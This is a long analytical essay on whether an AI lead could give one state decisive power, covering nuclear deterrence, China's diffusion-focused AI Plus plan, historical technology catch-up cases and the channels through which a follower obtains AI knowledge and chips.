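The attacker's plan has to work almost perfectly. If a country has ten submarines and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, there is still a 40% chance that at least one survives. This assumes that each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. A new detection method that worked on all of them at once would improve the attacker's odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods, even if superintelligence produces them.

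Weapons also take time to build. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A leader would need years to put its satellites and interceptors into orbit, where rivals could see them. But a follower that waited until it saw them might not be able to replace its own submarines in time. The same paper suggests that constant innovation could probably keep retaliation credible, but would risk a destabilising arms race.

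None of this protects a country that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

### Daring to use the advantage

Gwern asks what the winner of a race to AGI would do before its rivals caught up. This question applies even if all the technical problems are solved. Gwern cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to bomb Moscow at once. That might have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but it was never going to happen.

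Mateusz makes a similar point about the 1950s, when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from catching up. But the Soviet Union had its own bombs by then, so American restraint may show that deterrence worked, not that leaders are reluctant to use an advantage. Mateusz also cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed despite being far stronger than its opponents. But those wars show how hard it is to change another country's government. A leading state that only wanted to disable a rival's AI projects would have an easier task.

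Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers one answer to Gwern's question in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, block its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that support it. Its rivals would eventually find it better to accept this offer than to keep competing. Mateusz objects that the plan would work only if China cannot catch up without the coalition's chips.

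A leading state may be able to dominate the others without starting a war, so leaders' reluctance to start wars is weak protection for a follower. Davidson imagines a leader that simply outgrows everyone else, which would not require attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Pimpale argues that if a leader could win a nuclear war, the threat alone would give it enormous leverage.

### What a secret break in cryptography would be worth

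Suppose one state's unreleased AI models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the state told nobody. Suppose also that the weaknesses did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

If the weaknesses were serious enough, the state might be able to read its rivals' messages, including any it had recorded years earlier. It might also forge the digital signatures that computers use to check software updates, and so plant its own code in foreign networks. These abilities would help greatly in a war or a negotiation, but they would not reveal the position of a submarine that was keeping silent or stop a missile already in flight.

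This advantage might not last long, because other developers with similar models could probably find the same weaknesses without any leak or theft. A follower seven months behind might find them within a year, unless the work needed much more compute than the follower had.

The state would also find it hard to protect itself without giving the secret away. If it suddenly rushed its most sensitive networks onto post-quantum standards, a rival that noticed could guess why. Using the discovery too often would also reveal it, and the victims would change their codes.

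Defenders can protect themselves against the weakness without understanding it, because the post-quantum standards are public and a follower can adopt them. But large governments and companies with old equipment would probably be slow to switch, and the new encryption cannot protect messages that an enemy has already recorded.

A discovery like this would give its owner a large advantage for months or perhaps a few years, but not a decisive one. AGI could be different if it produced many such discoveries at once. A follower can replace one broken code, but it might not cope if its codes, radar and air defences all failed in the same month.

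### Which steps have the best support

The strongest argument against AGI being decisive is nuclear deterrence. To overcome it, the leading state would have to neutralise almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, using equipment that takes years to build. Doubters also argue that leads in AI disappear quickly. Evidence from the past few years supports this, but it is a weaker guide to a time when AI does most of the research.

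The strongest argument that AGI would be decisive is about speed. If progress became 50 or 100 times faster, a lead of a few months could equal decades of progress at today's pace, so the small lags between leader and followers today would not be reassuring. There is much less evidence that a leader could keep its discoveries secret or disarm a major nuclear power.

Doubt about dominance also changes what a state should do if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with payoffs whose order matters more than their exact size. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 if AGI is sure to be decisive, but they lower this to 3 because they doubt that it will be. They leave the payoff for the state that holds back at 0. But if the winner probably cannot dominate the loser, that payoff should be higher. If it is above 1, holding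 back is better than racing, even against a rival that is certain to race.

China has both nuclear weapons and AI models close to the frontier, so it can reasonably doubt that an American AGI would dominate it within a few years. But China would have to spend some of the money it saves by not racing on submarines, mobile launchers and secure communications, so that its nuclear deterrent survives whatever the United States builds.

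## Why wide adoption might matter more than invention

If nuclear deterrence and short-lived leads keep AGI from being decisive, the balance of power will depend on how much each country benefits from AI over many years. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that states have risen by spreading new technologies through their economies, which he calls diffusion, rather than by inventing them first. If he is right, a follower could in principle overtake a leader even if the leader's models stay better.

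### Engineers, not geniuses

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. He contrasts his theory with an older one, in which a country rises by dominating a few fast-growing "leading sectors", such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and earning near-monopoly profits from them.

A general-purpose technology does little for most businesses until someone adapts it to their work. An electric motor is no use to a sawmill until an engineer has connected it to the saws, and the next mill may need a different arrangement. A country therefore needs many ordinary engineers more than it needs a few brilliant scientists. Ding calls the schools and programmes that train these engineers "skill infrastructure". The engineers also need links to the people making breakthroughs, so that what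 a university or leading company learns reaches other firms. Ding said on the Sinica podcast, in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025), that having brilliant Silicon Valleys matters less than connecting them well to places like Iowa City.

A government that agreed with Ding would spend more on ordinary engineering courses and on helping unglamorous companies use existing technology, while one that followed the leading-sector theory would guard its best inventions and train elite researchers.

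### Testing the theory on past revolutions

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses Ding's test of the two theories on three industrial revolutions. Both theories can explain Britain's success in the first, so the question is how Britain succeeded. Ding argues that its trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Machines and factories then spread across many industries.

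The second industrial revolution is a better test of the theories. Germany had the top chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. According to Ding, American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through manufacturing and applied basic chemical processes in many industries. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and should have overtaken the United States if leading sectors determine which economy leads. It did not, which Ding attributes to computers spreading faster and more widely through the American economy. He also statistically compares software engineering training and the spread of computers across a larger group of countries.

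Three revolutions are a small sample, and each outcome has other possible explanations. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was too small to catch up and too reluctant to reform its economy. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. China's total output is now around 65% of America's, and China is further behind in efficiency than in size.

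Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding does not specify in advance which institutions will spread a technology well, which risks calling them good only because the technology spread. This problem matters more to a government choosing a strategy today. Ding accepts that the institutions' form has changed, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees, but says their function has stayed the same.

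The historical cases also support a follower strategy less strongly than the theory does. Ding told Kuo that in all three revolutions, several advanced economies were competing to make the main breakthroughs. The eventual winners were close to the frontier themselves, and adoption made the difference between countries of roughly similar ability. The cases therefore support staying months behind, but they provide little evidence that a state five years behind could compensate with good engineering schools.

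### AI as a normal technology

Ding expects a general-purpose technology to take decades after it appears to have its full effect on productivity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, not a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They write that in areas where mistakes could do serious harm, AI adoption "lags decades behind innovation".

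Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since restated the position for a time of much stronger models in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than the models will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want institutions to remove such bottlenecks where they safely can, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

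A short lag matters less when adoption is slow. If it takes thirty years to put AI to full use, a follower that gets each model seven months late loses about 2% of that time. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would help followers most. But slow adoption also delays the benefits. A government that gave up frontier research to transform its factories might change leadership several times before it saw most of them.

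Daniel Drezner sees this as a general problem with Ding's theory. If countries overtake each other because of choices made decades earlier, few politicians have a reason to make those choices. Ding adds that the benefits of adoption are spread thinly across the economy, whereas help for a leading sector goes to a small group. That group can lobby for subsidies more easily than thousands of small firms.

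### China's AI Plus plan

China has made adoption a national campaign. It introduced the AI Plus initiative in 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed instructions for carrying it out. The government wants the adoption rate of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In December 2025 eight ministries added a plan for manufacturing. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, the Harvard researcher says these documents cover individual production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles.

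Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School call this a "diffusion-forward" strategy in an April 2026 working paper, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*. In their account, American companies treat AI mainly as a way to do more intellectual work, while Beijing treats it as an input to production. The Chinese state also invests in industries such as chips and robotics through more than 2,000 government funds, and local governments turn Beijing's goals into their own targets.

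Their main example is UBTECH, a robot maker based in Shenzhen. The city government of Liuzhou, a centre of car production, invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring its robots into local supply chains. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant reportedly made its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. This shows how quickly Chinese industry can scale up production, but not how much useful work the robots do. Chen says UBTECH's robots still need much improvement and that robot hands remain far clumsier than human ones.

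Chinese local governments subsidise ordinary users of AI too, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. Many cities give small firms "model vouchers" that help pay for access to existing models, so the firms can try AI without hiring their own specialists. "Compute vouchers", typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, pay for time in data centres. They can cover a small specialised model or a start-up's running costs, but are far too small for a frontier training run. The schemes need continuous funding, and poorer cities may cut them if they bring no quick return. Companies are also allowed to buy only models registered with the national internet regulator, and China's rules on data and content slow down experiments.

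### How well China adopts technology

Ding himself doubts that China is good at adopting new technologies widely. He says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is much better at inventing technologies than at adopting them, and he applied the idea to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024). His shorter essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), compares China with the Soviet Union. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country. One comparison of nine fields ranked it best at pioneering new technologies and worst at adopting them across the economy. Western observers impressed by Sputnik, the first satellite, were surprised when Soviet productivity growth slowed.

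Ding cites an international index of digital technology access and use that ranked China 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. Ding regards high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions to this slow adoption, but the fast-follow plan that Scott Alexander describes treats China's record in rail and manufacturing as a reason for confidence.

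Ding also counted the universities able to train an average AI engineer, which he defined as those with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, China had 29 and the United States had 159. More than 500 Chinese universities now offer AI-related degrees, according to *From Vouchers to Visas*, but a university can offer a degree without employing anyone who meets Ding's standard.

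His figures all predate the State Council's instructions of August 2025, so they cannot show whether the campaign is working. Newer figures measure supply better than use. The HBS AI Institute reports that the internet regulator had registered 1,177 generative AI services by early 2026, nearly a quarter of them linked to the state, but a registered service may have millions of users or almost none. The institute also notes that AI deployment remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, the opposite of what Ding's theory calls for.

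The official targets have a similar weakness. Victor Seow, a historian of technology, asks in his review of Ding's book who decides what counts as successful adoption. A factory can install an AI agent without producing more, and an official who must meet a 70% target has a strong incentive to count that as adoption.

### Jiang Yuhao's doubts about productivity

Adoption makes a country stronger only if it raises output. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao questions whether AI has raised output, in an essay described in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Citing United Nations reports, Jiang argues that the gains have gone mainly to data centre operators and software developers, while productivity in other industries has stagnated, especially in America. He blames Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know how to do many things they cannot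 put into words. On this view, AI can edit documents and summarise meetings but cannot learn the unwritten skills of a factory floor.

Jiang's productivity evidence is more convincing than his account of what AI can do. AI agents now complete software projects that take skilled people many hours, which is far beyond summarising meetings. Weak productivity outside the technology industry is what Ding's theory predicts for the early years of a general-purpose technology. But productivity would also be weak there if AI never became very useful in those industries, and a few years of data cannot show which explanation is right.

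Jiang supports AI Plus and presents his argument as a criticism of American technology companies. He thinks open-source models combined with workers' knowledge of their trades will let small firms succeed where expensive proprietary systems have not. Yet if unwritten skills are the obstacle, they should hold back China's plan even more than America's, because China is betting on physical production. Chen similarly points out that today's leading models learn mostly from text, but a robot on a production line has to judge distances and anticipate moving objects. He therefore calls frontier progress arguably the most important upstream influence on China's strategy. This leaves a fast follower partly dependent on others for the breakthrough its factories need.

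### The leader can adopt too

Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to build the skills AI requires. On his evidence, the United States, which leads in models, is also more likely to lead in adoption. China can take reassurance from his theory only if it has improved a great deal since he collected his data.

Chen argues that a lead in models does not by itself produce the suppliers, investors and willing manufacturers that wide use requires. He points to Tesla, which he says has arguably the best self-driving system in the world but still needed years of work with factories and suppliers to mass-produce competitive cars. China already has many of those suppliers, and it can export its robots and industrial systems along with its cheap models if they succeed at home. Chen thinks the United States could respond by retraining workers and using government purchases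 to bring AI into manufacturing and public services.

A simple calculation shows how much more widely a follower would need to use AI to make up for weaker models. Suppose a country's gain from AI equals the share of its work that uses AI multiplied by the value of AI in each use. If the leader uses AI in 40% of its work and the follower's models are worth 80% as much, the follower matches the leader by using AI in 50% of its work. If its models are worth half as much, it needs 80%. If they are worth less than 40% as much, it cannot match the leader even by using AI in all of its work. The numbers are invented and real economies are less tidy, but the share of work that uses AI cannot exceed 100%, while the quality of models has no obvious limit. A follower that adopts well can therefore make up for a modest capability gap but not for one that keeps growing.

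### If AGI does the work of adoption

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier general-purpose technologies because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. Steam engines and electric motors could not train mechanics or redesign factories, but an AI system that can do an engineer's job could study a company's records, write the software the company needs and teach its staff to use it.

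This would remove the shortage of engineers at the centre of Ding's theory, because a country could run as many artificial engineers as its data centres allowed instead of spending decades training people. The advantage would then go to the leader, which has the most computing power and the best models. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) explains that many people in AI expect something like this. They think superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. If full adoption took two years instead of thirty, a seven-month lag would take up 29% of that time instead of 2%.

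Kapoor and colleagues do not think AI is close to this on open-ended work. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on messier ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. Adapting AI to an old factory is often messy work too. But the tests used 2026 models, and they plan to repeat them because they expect the models to improve.

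Even very capable AI systems would need machines to control and permission to control them. They could not make a clinical trial shorter than the time a drug takes to show its effects, and a government might forbid them to run a power station. Because the remaining bottlenecks would be physical and political, China's shortage of good engineers would matter much less. China could keep an advantage because it has more factories to put AI into and a state that can order companies to cooperate.

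Ding's theory is a better guide to the years before AGI than to the years after it, because AGI could do most of the engineering that adoption requires. The theory supports a state that follows because it expects AGI late, since that state has decades to train engineers and modernise its industry. A state that expects AGI soon but doubts it will be decisive needs a different argument, because the slow adoption it is counting on may end when AGI arrives.

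## States that caught up in strategic technologies, and one that did not

A follower must acquire a technology before it can adopt it widely. The Soviet Union managed the first step with the atomic bomb, South Korea with memory chips and China with high-speed trains. But the Soviet Union fell further behind when it tried to copy IBM's computers.

### Why being behind can help

In the 1960s the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that backward countries have certain advantages. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch‐Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, illustrates this with steel. In the late nineteenth century, the most efficient size for a steelworks kept growing. Britain had industrialised first, so its money was tied up in older, smaller plants. Germany could start with the newest equipment, and soon had better blast furnaces than Britain. In the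 1890s new British steelworks were still a quarter to a third the size of German ones. Plants this large needed more capital than a latecomer's investors could easily supply, so latecomers developed special institutions to raise it.

Gerschenkron also noticed that latecomers were slow to master machine tools, which required unusual skills. A follower needs a certain level of skill, which economists call absorptive capacity, before it can use what it copies. Blueprints are of little use to a country without engineers who can read them, correct their mistakes and fill in what they omit. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, cite the economist Keller's view that countries have no global pool of technology to draw on. Much of the knowledge is local and tacit, meaning that people have it but have never written it down.

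### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists were closer behind the Americans than many people in Washington realised. According to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. British government scientists estimated about 11 kilograms the same year. The German invasion then stopped most of the Soviet research, and in early 1945 the project still had no more than about a thousand people. Stalin made it a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

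Much of the knowledge came from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also passed on American findings on plutonium's tendency to split on its own, which Soviet scientists could not measure because they had no plutonium. Khariton told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov wrote that espionage let them bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

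Estimates of the time saved vary. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Holloway thinks espionage as a whole saved months or even years. A book review published by the CIA calls the Soviet test the direct result of spying on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Holloway's view is more convincing, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic problem and spent much of the next four years on things spies could not supply.

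Uranium was the biggest of these. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had tried to keep the world's supply under Western control, and claimed that December that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But Soviet scientists had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviet Union discovered large deposits in its occupation zone in Germany. By 1951 the programme involved over 600,000 people, including 200,000 in Eastern Europe, most of them mining uranium.

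The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The speed shocked Americans, but Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. Problems had closed the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

The United States did not use its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb to disarm the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would give him political leverage. Stalin refused to look intimidated and told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He could do this because the United States was demobilising, its people were tired of war, and he did not expect an attack. A follower facing a rival more willing to fight would have less reason to feel safe.

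### South Korean memory chips

In 1983 South Korea's semiconductor industry mostly assembled chips from imported parts. That February Lee Byung-Chul, the founder of Samsung, decided to invest heavily in DRAM, the chips that computers use as working memory. American and Japanese companies had developed 64K DRAM chips in 1979, and Samsung developed its own in November 1983, about four years later. According to *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (Kim, 1997), Samsung learned so quickly by licensing designs from Micron in the United States and Sharp in Japan, and by opening a subsidiary in Silicon Valley that developed products for its Korean factories to make.

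The gap narrowed with each generation of chips. *FAB / Vol. II* puts it at about three years in 1984, two in 1986, one in 1988 and zero in 1990. Samsung became the world's largest DRAM producer in 1992.

Samsung had to catch up in DRAM while a new generation of chips arrived every three or four years. Shin explains that it copied a method Japanese companies had used against the Americans, who brought out a new generation each time the Japanese caught up with the last one. In the late 1970s the Japanese companies began developing two generations at once, and they produced a 64K chip at nearly the same time as their American rivals. Samsung later did the same with the 4M and 16M generations. The method works only if the follower can predict what comes next, which was fairly easy in DRAM because each generation was the same kind of chip with four times as much memory. Kim points out that companies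 competed mainly on how efficiently they could manufacture the chips.

Samsung could buy its production machines instead of building them. In 1989 Korean chipmakers still bought 97% of their equipment and 90% of their raw materials abroad. When the industry was deciding whether to move to larger silicon wafers, Samsung moved early and got a discount from equipment makers who were short of orders. The new equipment cost Samsung 1.2 times as much as the old and produced 1.8 times the output, which meant 50% more chips for each dollar invested.

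It did need a lot of money. Samsung's chip business had lost over $300 million by the end of 1986, according to *FAB / Vol. II*. Samsung could survive the losses because it was a chaebol, a family-controlled group of companies that can move money from one business to another. Shin gives most of the credit to the chaebol and notes that a government research institute thought Korea too small and poor for the industry. Kim gives the state a larger role, because the chaebol had grown rich in the 1970s under a policy of subsidising companies that delivered results. Both accounts can be right, since the state helped to create the chaebol, which later went into chips despite the institute's doubts.

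The trade dispute between the United States and Japan, the leading chip producers, also helped Korea. Japanese producers had allegedly tried to drive Korean companies out of the market by selling chips at very low prices. In 1986 the United States accused Japan of using the same tactic and made it sign an agreement that effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. The agreement gave Korean companies time to recover their investments.

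Hyundai's experience suggests how much absorptive capacity mattered. The company entered the industry in the same year as Samsung and also opened a Silicon Valley subsidiary, but it had never made electronics. It began with a more difficult kind of memory chip and could not manufacture it reliably. It then licensed DRAM designs from a small American company, but fewer than 30% of the 256K chips it made from them worked. Hyundai learned the process by making chips for Texas Instruments under contract, and became profitable only in 1988. It had also chosen a worse product and a worse partner than Samsung, so inexperience was probably not the only cause of its difficulties.

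### Chinese high-speed rail

Japan opened its first bullet train line in 1964, but China was still struggling to build a reliable high-speed train almost forty years later. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021), a report by a Washington think tank that strongly criticises Chinese policy, describes several failed attempts. The most ambitious, the China Star, reached 321 kilometres an hour in trials, but its bearings overheated at top speed and the railway ministry gave up on it.

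In 2004 China's railway ministry invited foreign companies to bid to supply about 200 trains. To win, a company had to transfer its technology to a Chinese partner and sell the trains under a Chinese brand. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the companies also had to hand over later improvements. Bombardier of Canada, Alstom of France and a group led by Japan's Kawasaki shared the first contracts, worth $1.4 billion. Alstom transferred ten key technologies and more than 25,000 documents, and trained over 500 staff.

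Within three years Chinese factories were making high-speed trains based on foreign designs. By the end of 2013 China had over 10,000 kilometres of high-speed line, more than the European Union had, according to the World Bank's *Cost of High Speed Rail in China One Third Lower* (2014). Construction cost at most two-thirds as much as in other countries.

China still had to learn to design trains, because its engineers had learned from the contracts how to make particular parts but not how to develop new ones. Jia Limin, who heads China's high-speed rail innovation programme, told Krystal Hu that China could not have achieved anything without the foreign companies, but that they would not share their core technology. From 2006 the government assigned more than 10,000 researchers, engineers and other experts to the problem. In 2016 China introduced the Fuxing, which it says uses only Chinese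 technology. Foreign manufacturers have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of infringing their patents, so the claim remains in dispute.

*Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021) examines what happened to the imported knowledge. In an article for LSE, the researchers report that patent applications rose by 42% in the cities and technologies that received it. Excluding the train makers and their suppliers, the rise was 20%. But companies with no connection to the railways benefited only in cities where universities had already done related research. This is good evidence for absorptive capacity, because the same national policy had different effects depending on what people in each city already knew.

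The foreign companies could have refused to cooperate, but each feared that a competitor would accept. ITIF reports that executives at Siemens and Kawasaki also thought it would be many years, perhaps decades, before Chinese companies threatened them. By 2012 Alstom was refusing to transfer the technology for its fastest trains, but Chinese manufacturers no longer depended on it.

### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

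In the 1960s Soviet factories made many kinds of computer, and a program written for one usually did not run on another. IBM's System/360, which went into production in 1964 and 1965, was a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. A Soviet family compatible with System/360 would also be able to run IBM's software.

In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*, V. K. Levin, the engineer who led the pilot project, defends the decision to copy IBM. He writes that nobody in the Soviet Union had seriously tried to create comparable system software, and that Soviet bookshops already sold translated IBM manuals. The government considered buying licences from Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens but did not provide the foreign currency in time. It settled on IBM's design at the end of 1969.

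The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged the Soviet version, called Ryad, to be at least three years behind schedule. A Soviet academician had estimated its development cost at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, while IBM had spent about $5 billion on the original. Official exchange rates are a poor guide to Soviet costs, but the number of workers also suggests great inefficiency. Soviet sources said 300,000 people were working on Ryad across the Soviet bloc, when the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000.

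Soviet engineers understood the design well enough to build a prototype, which passed its tests in 1971, but they could not get enough parts to mass-produce it. The CIA calculated that 3,000 of the simpler computers would need 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. The Soviet Union made only 30 to 40 million in 1972, and military equipment also needed the best of those. The 3,000 computers would also need 10,000 magnetic disc units, which Soviet factories hardly made. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had been aiming for 3,000 to 5,000 computers a year by 1975, but expected it to make a few hundred.

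A Western embargo made it harder to fix these shortages. Soviet buyers obtained many individual machines for making chips, some of them illegally, but no complete chip factory. The Soviet Union may also have secretly acquired IBM computers to study. The CIA thought this probably helped with the prototypes but did not speed up the move from laboratory to mass production.

By then IBM was replacing the System/360 with the more advanced System/370. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), Soviet-bloc computers were about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s. The CIA predicted that by the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models from the early 1970s, a lag of about fifteen years.

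It is less clear that copying caused the decline. An original Soviet design would have needed the same scarce chips and discs. The CIA considered copying IBM sound, but objected that Soviet factories would keep making the copied design long after IBM had improved on it. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes Ryad as backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological, political and economic importance.

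### What separated success from failure

Three conditions seem to have helped the successful followers, although none of them had all three in full.

| | Did the target stand still? | Could the follower get the production machines? | Did the leader stop the transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Yes | It had to build most of them | It tried, but spies got through |
| Korean memory chips | No, but its path was predictable | Yes, from abroad | No, foreign companies sold licences |
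| Chinese high-speed rail | Mostly | Yes, with training | No, suppliers competed for contracts |
| Soviet computers | No | Only some of them | Partly, through an embargo |

The bomb and the computers are worth comparing because the Soviet Union copied both, with capable scientists and stolen information each time. A copy of the 1945 American bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, even if the Americans had built better ones since. But each new IBM model made an outdated computer worse value by comparison. The Soviet Union also needed only a few bombs at first and would pay almost anything for them, whereas it needed thousands of computers at a price ordinary factories could afford. The ES-1030, a medium-sized Ryad model, cost about $1.2 million at the official exchange rate, compared with about $250,000 for a similar IBM model.

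The Korean case shows that a follower can catch up with a leader that is still advancing if it knows where the technology is heading and can buy the machines it needs. Soviet computer designers could also see where IBM was heading, but they could not make enough chips to keep up.

### Followers that nobody remembers

These comparisons are weak evidence because three of the four followers are famous for having succeeded. If twenty states had tried to copy a strategic technology and only three had managed it, a historian who studied those three might find that all of them had strong government support. This would prove little if most of the seventeen failures had it too. Shin makes a similar criticism of Gerschenkron, whose theory came from successful latecomers and does not explain the unsuccessful ones. The research on pioneering companies that Golder and Tellis corrected had the opposite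 bias, in favor of pioneers.

The same problem affects arguments about technology blockades. In *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*, Ningrong Liu (2026) argues that blockades push China to become self-reliant sooner. He points out that China built its own nuclear weapons after Soviet experts left, its own satellite navigation system after tensions over Taiwan, and its own space station after the United States excluded it from the international one. These examples are all successes, but they leave out the Soviet Union, which also had strong reasons to become self-reliant in computers and failed to do so.

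Comparing successes and failures in the same country or industry gives stronger evidence than looking at successes alone. China failed to build a reliable high-speed train before 2004 and succeeded after foreign companies began teaching its engineers, which suggests that outside help mattered. In semiconductors, the lead in memory chips passed from the United States to Japan and then to Korea, but Intel, which invented the microprocessor in 1971, was still the leading producer of microprocessors when Shin wrote in 2015. Shin notes that memory chips depend more on capital and less on design than any other kind of chip. Followers seem to catch up more easily where money and manufacturing skill matter most.

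### Which conditions hold for AI

China has the absorptive capacity to follow in AI. Min and colleagues compared the subjects of Chinese and American research papers and found that the lag between them had disappeared by 2018, which they credit partly to open publication and researchers returning from abroad. A state with few experienced AI researchers would be more like Hyundai in 1983, and could waste years on a licensed or stolen system it did not know how to improve.

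Frontier AI keeps improving, and could improve much faster if AI takes over AI research. As long as progress comes mostly from larger versions of known designs, a follower can prepare for the next generation, as Samsung did. But if the leader discovers a different approach and keeps it secret, the follower may perfect a design the leader has already abandoned. That would matter less in factories, where an older model is often good enough.

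The condition China most clearly lacks is free access to production machines, because American export controls restrict both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In this respect it is closer to the Soviet computer industry than to Samsung. But a trained model is a file, so a follower that has trained one good model can copy it to every factory at almost no cost, rather than manufacturing thousands of units as the Soviet Union had to do with its computers. Each factory still needs chips to run the model, so a shortage would limit how widely the country could use it.

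It is uncertain whether the leader will tolerate copying. American AI companies compete for customers much as the train manufacturers did, but their government is trying to hold China back. Of these cases, only the Soviet bomb offers much evidence about whether a leader would use its advantage to dominate a rival, since the others were mainly commercial contests. The United States showed restraint then, but it was tired of war, and a single case is weak evidence.

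All three successful followers also had plenty of time. The Soviet Union needed four years to test a bomb, even with stolen designs and almost unlimited resources. Samsung needed nine years to become the largest DRAM producer, and China needed twelve to get from its first technology transfer contracts to a train it claimed as its own design. Chinese AI developers are starting only months behind, which is a much better position, but a state that let its lag grow to several years could not count on closing it quickly.

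## What a follower needs from the leader: open knowledge, model access and chips

Chinese AI developers are only months behind the leaders partly because they get so much from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, researchers and data, and an American part, which comes from smuggled chips, training on American models' answers, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the help that American models give Chinese engineers. They ask whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. A follower needs to know how far behind it would fall if the American part disappeared, which it cannot infer from today's lag because most of these channels have been open.

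### The channels

| Channel | What the follower gets | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods, and proof that they work | AI companies, by publishing less |
| Researchers who change jobs or return home | Know-how that nobody has written down | Employers, through pay; governments, through visa rules |
| Access to the leader's models | Answers to train on, and help with research | The companies that run the models |
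| Training data and practice tasks for sale | Material for learning by trial and error | The sellers, or their government |
| Chips, bought or smuggled | Compute at home | The leader's government, with help from transit countries |
| Rented data centres abroad | Compute without importing chips | The leader's government and the host country |
| Theft | Secret methods or a finished model | Companies' security teams and counter-intelligence services |

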